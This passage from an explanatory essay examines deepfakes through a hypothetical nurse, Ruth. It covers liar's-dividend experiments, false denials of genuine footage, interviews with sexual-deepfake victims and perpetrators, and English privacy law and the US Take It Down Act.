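Fabricated images also make it easier for some people than others to claim that a real one is fake, because forgers choose their targets, whereas in randomized response every nurse flips the same coins. A famous actress can point to hundreds of forgeries of herself, while Ruth has to explain why anyone would forge a picture of a nurse. This is getting easier to explain. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, cite a survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, in which 14% said that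 someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. Still, a viewer who thinks forgery happens mainly to celebrities will give Ruth little benefit of the doubt.

The most serious difference is that a picture contains clues to whether it is genuine. A yes dictated by the coin looks the same as an honest yes, so studying it more closely reveals nothing. Ruth's photo, however, may show a scar that only people close to her know about. If such a detail is 20 times as likely to appear in a genuine picture as in a forgery, a viewer who first put the chance that the photo was genuine at 10%, or odds of 1:9, should now put the odds at 20:9, or 69%. If the former boyfriend also has a message in which Ruth asks him to delete the photo, and that message is ten times as likely if the photo is genuine, the odds become 200:9, or 96%.

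Software can supply more clues. Suppose a detector passes 95% of genuine pictures and mistakenly passes 10% of forgeries. A pass then multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 9.5, so a viewer who thought it 10% likely to be genuine would now think it 51% likely. Some cameras and editing programs can also attach a digital signature that records where a file came from. These tools help people prove that a picture is forged, but they also make it harder to deny a genuine one.

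A fabricated face gives much better cover if it replaces the real one before anybody else sees it. *Saving 'Souls'?* (Moosavian, 2026) describes *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 documentary about LGBTQ+ people fleeing persecution. The filmmakers overlaid volunteers' faces on those of the people they had filmed. Viewers never receive the original, just as a data collector never receives the true answer when a phone adds noise before sending its report. Ruth can't do this for a photo her former boyfriend already has.

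### Experiments on false claims of forgery

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gains by falsely claiming that genuine evidence is fake. Ruth would benefit this way if people believed her claim that the real photo is fake. Researchers have mostly studied the liar's dividend in politicians, who have more reason than most people to deny embarrassing recordings.

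Between February 2021 and November 2022, a research team ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real incident in which one of four politicians, all out of office by then, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Many then read a reply that the researchers had written in the politician's name, claiming that the story was misinformation or that the video was a deepfake. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another accused political opponents. In most of the experiments, a comparison group saw no reply.

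Both versions of the reply increased willingness to support the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations among people who had read about the incident. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply were unwilling to support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile. Among people who had watched the video, only one of four tests found a gain, which came from the reply that blamed opponents in an experiment just after the 2022 elections.

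These gains didn't always come from disbelief. In one experiment, researchers asked people directly whether the politician had really said the words. Among those who saw no reply, 44% believed the politician had, compared with about 35% of those who read a reply claiming misinformation. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no clear fall in belief, although support still rose. Some people may have only wanted a reason to stay loyal, and Ruth's friends might treat her denial the same way.

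The experiments are weaker evidence that common forgeries help the person making the denial. In one, claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing, but not significantly better than a denial that didn't mention misinformation. In another, the benefit of the claim practically disappeared when participants also read a fact-check rejecting it.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that false claims about a video would work better on people who had not already seen it. Participants in the American experiments had found half of the videos somewhat familiar. In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed each participant in a German sample genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the video on social media with the claim that the politician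 was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

| | American experiments | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who watched a video | 3,467 adults | 182 adults, mostly students |
| Content | Insensitive or embarrassing remarks | Slurred speech, supposedly from drinking |
| Alternative to the false claim | No reply | An apology |
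| Measure | Willingness to support the politician | Ratings of leadership ability |
| Result for video | A gain in one of four tests | A gain for both politicians |

On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1 on average, while those who read the apology rated both at about 3.0. The claim also made people more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video. But for one of the two videos, the average answer was still only 4.1, where 4 meant undecided.

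The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so the German result may partly reflect the damage done by confessing. Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge that a group with no reply would be a useful addition. Their analysis also supports this explanation, since belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings. The American design is closer to Ruth's choice between denying the photo and ignoring it, and in that design denying a video usually brought no benefit.

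Convincing fake video has become far more common since these experiments, so viewers may now accept such denials more readily. But none of the experiments tested a private person or an intimate picture, and most of the mock jurors who heard a governor simply call a screenshot fake still believed it.

### The same doubt helps wrongdoers

Ruth's coins create doubt only about her own answer, but anyone can cast doubt on an image, including someone whose wrongdoing it shows. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". That year an American mayor claimed that someone had engineered recordings of him insulting women and Black people, although experts confirmed they were genuine. If a nurse filmed Ruth's manager harassing her, he could also claim the video was fake.

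*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (2026) looks at this problem in war crimes cases. A state may claim that footage of its guards mistreating prisoners is fabricated, or a militia leader may claim that a video from social media was planted or altered. Such a claim may help the accused even if it doesn't persuade the judges that the footage is fake, because they may give the footage less weight or the case may be delayed while experts test it. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) points out that generating media costs less than authenticating it thoroughly, and the party that relies on genuine footage may have to bear that cost.

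Courts can reduce the problem by asking for a specific reason to doubt a recording, as American judges do with WhatsApp chats. But a rule strict enough to stop a militia leader from dismissing genuine footage as fake would also stop Ruth from dismissing her genuine photo. To protect her and not him, people would have to judge what the picture shows and whether anyone has a right to see it.

### Harm that doesn't depend on belief

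Premise 5 assumes that a forgery does harm by misleading viewers. Qiwei and colleagues separate that harm from the harm to the person shown. A fake video of a friend asking for money hurts the viewer who falls for it. A sexual forgery harms the person shown by using her likeness without her consent, whether or not anyone is misled. They note that forums for such images already routinely label them as fake. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, similarly found a label inappropriate in a case about sexual images because "the harms stem from the sharing and viewing of these images".

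Most technical research on deepfakes has nevertheless concentrated on deception. Qiwei and colleagues examined 39 highly cited papers from 2020 to 2025 on defenses against synthetic images. None presented a defense designed specifically for sexual forgeries, and 34 didn't mention them. The search terms may partly explain this, since they included "detection" and "watermark" but not the tools that alter photos to disrupt image generators. Still, even a perfect detector wouldn't address what troubles many victims. In *I Was Deepfaked by a Classmate*, a woman whose classmate altered a photo of her and her friends writes that "the issue isn't whether it looks real". Anyone who knew them could see that the bodies weren't theirs, but she feared that the image would reappear later in her life.

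In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators of this kind of abuse in Australia. Some of the perpetrators depended on being believed. A friend threatened one woman with fake naked photos and said he would tell people she had sent them to him. Someone else put a woman's face on another person's naked body and opened an account in her name on OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual content. She found out at work when acquaintances messaged her.

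Others did not need anyone to believe the pictures were real. One man made sexual pictures of his male friends for bachelor parties and had some printed on T-shirts. Another enjoyed it when his friends asked how he had made a picture, which they would ask only if they knew it was fake. A woman whose abusive former partner had made images of her as she was leaving him said that he wanted to humiliate her in front of her family and that "it was about control". Perpetrators also named revenge and curiosity about the technology as motives, and four victims described strangers who demanded money.

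One perpetrator used the idea behind Premise 5 as an excuse. He said images are harmful when people make them look real and share them to damage a reputation, but harmless when they are "clearly done as a joke". Flynn and colleagues describe this distinction as a way of minimizing the abuse. They add that before 2023, England and Wales excluded sexual deepfakes from their intimate image laws for a similar reason, that the images were fake.

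The interviews can't show how common each motive is, because the sample was small and a recruitment company found the participants. But they show that a victim can suffer even if nobody believes the image. Keren-Paz describes the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist whose face appeared in a sexual video that was spread widely in an attempt to silence her criticism of the government. She could tell that it wasn't her, but she went to hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety, and afterwards censored what she posted online.

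### How viewers judge the person in a labeled fake

A label might at least protect a victim's reputation, if viewers who know that a picture is fake think no less of her. The evidence is indirect. Keren-Paz cites a survey by Kugler and Pace, who found that people considered sexual deepfakes harmful and deserving of punishment even when a label identified them as fake. They also found that people judged sexual deepfakes to be as harmful as genuine intimate images shared without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Those answers are about the person who made or shared the image, so we can't tell from them what respondents thought of the person in it.

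Two other studies that Keren-Paz cites did measure how people judge the target of a claim they shouldn't take literally. In 1984 the psychologist Wegner reported that the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" damaged Jeanie's reputation about as much as a sentence saying she did. Jazaieri and Rucker (2025) found that people thought worse of someone after watching satire about that person than after direct criticism, and that comments on satirical YouTube videos contained more dehumanizing language than comments on critical ones.

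These results suggest that a mental association can outlast the knowledge that a claim is false. If so, Ruth's colleagues might think of the fabricated drug video whenever somebody asked who should hold the keys to the medicine cabinet, even though they all knew it was fake. But slapping a brother and appearing in a satirical video are different from appearing in a sexual forgery. A direct test would show some viewers a harmless picture of a person and others a labeled forgery, then ask both groups whether they would hire or trust that person. If both groups answered alike, the result would support Premise 5 for reputations, though not for the humiliation that victims describe.

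### Treating a false image as a breach of privacy

English defamation law comes close to adopting Premise 5, because a claimant has to show that a publication would lower her reputation. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), two television actors sued over a newspaper's use of images from a pornographic computer game that put their faces on other people's bodies. The article made clear that the images were fake, and the actors lost.

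Keren-Paz argues that privacy law offers a better remedy because English courts ask whether information is private, not whether it is true. He compares private information to a gene that comes in several variants. If the gene is private, so is every variant. Someone's naked body is private, so a false picture of it invades her privacy just as a true one would. He also argues that if privacy law covered only true facts, a victim would have to tell her opponent and the court whether the picture showed her real body, which is what she wants to keep to herself.

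Some legal scholars disagree, arguing that a manipulated image discloses nothing private because the event never happened. Liability could also lead courts to punish satire. Keren-Paz is less certain about images that everyone knows are fake, and proposes liability for them only provisionally. He would also exempt people who make an image for their own use and never share it. Moosavian would have courts weigh privacy against free expression and consider whether an image is satirical, hateful or clearly fictional. She argues that English privacy law already covers false written information, so false pictures are a logical next step, but judges would first have to settle how far the law protects a person's image in general.

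### What removal laws add

A successful privacy claim could give Ruth damages, or an injunction against the person who uploaded the image, even if that person is anonymous. In Britain it is now a crime to create or share a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent. Australia's online safety regulator can order platforms to remove such images or face penalties.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are genuine or AI forgeries. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Ruth could use this procedure for her former boyfriend's photo without having to say whether it is genuine. Removal also reduces the harm that comes from people looking at the image, which denying that it is genuine cannot do.

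The Act defines a digital forgery as an image that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. A crude image that everyone recognizes as fake may therefore fall outside the Act, although it could humiliate the person depicted just as much.

The laws also work slowly, and often only after the victim has found the image herself. Three of the victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed had gone to the police, who took no action beyond advising one woman to change her phone number and telling another to delete the photo. Qiwei and colleagues report that after Britain made it a crime to share sexual forgeries, the abuse moved to encrypted apps and platforms that ignored the law. When the model-sharing site CivitAI banned AI models that imitate real people, users moved them to another site, Hugging Face.
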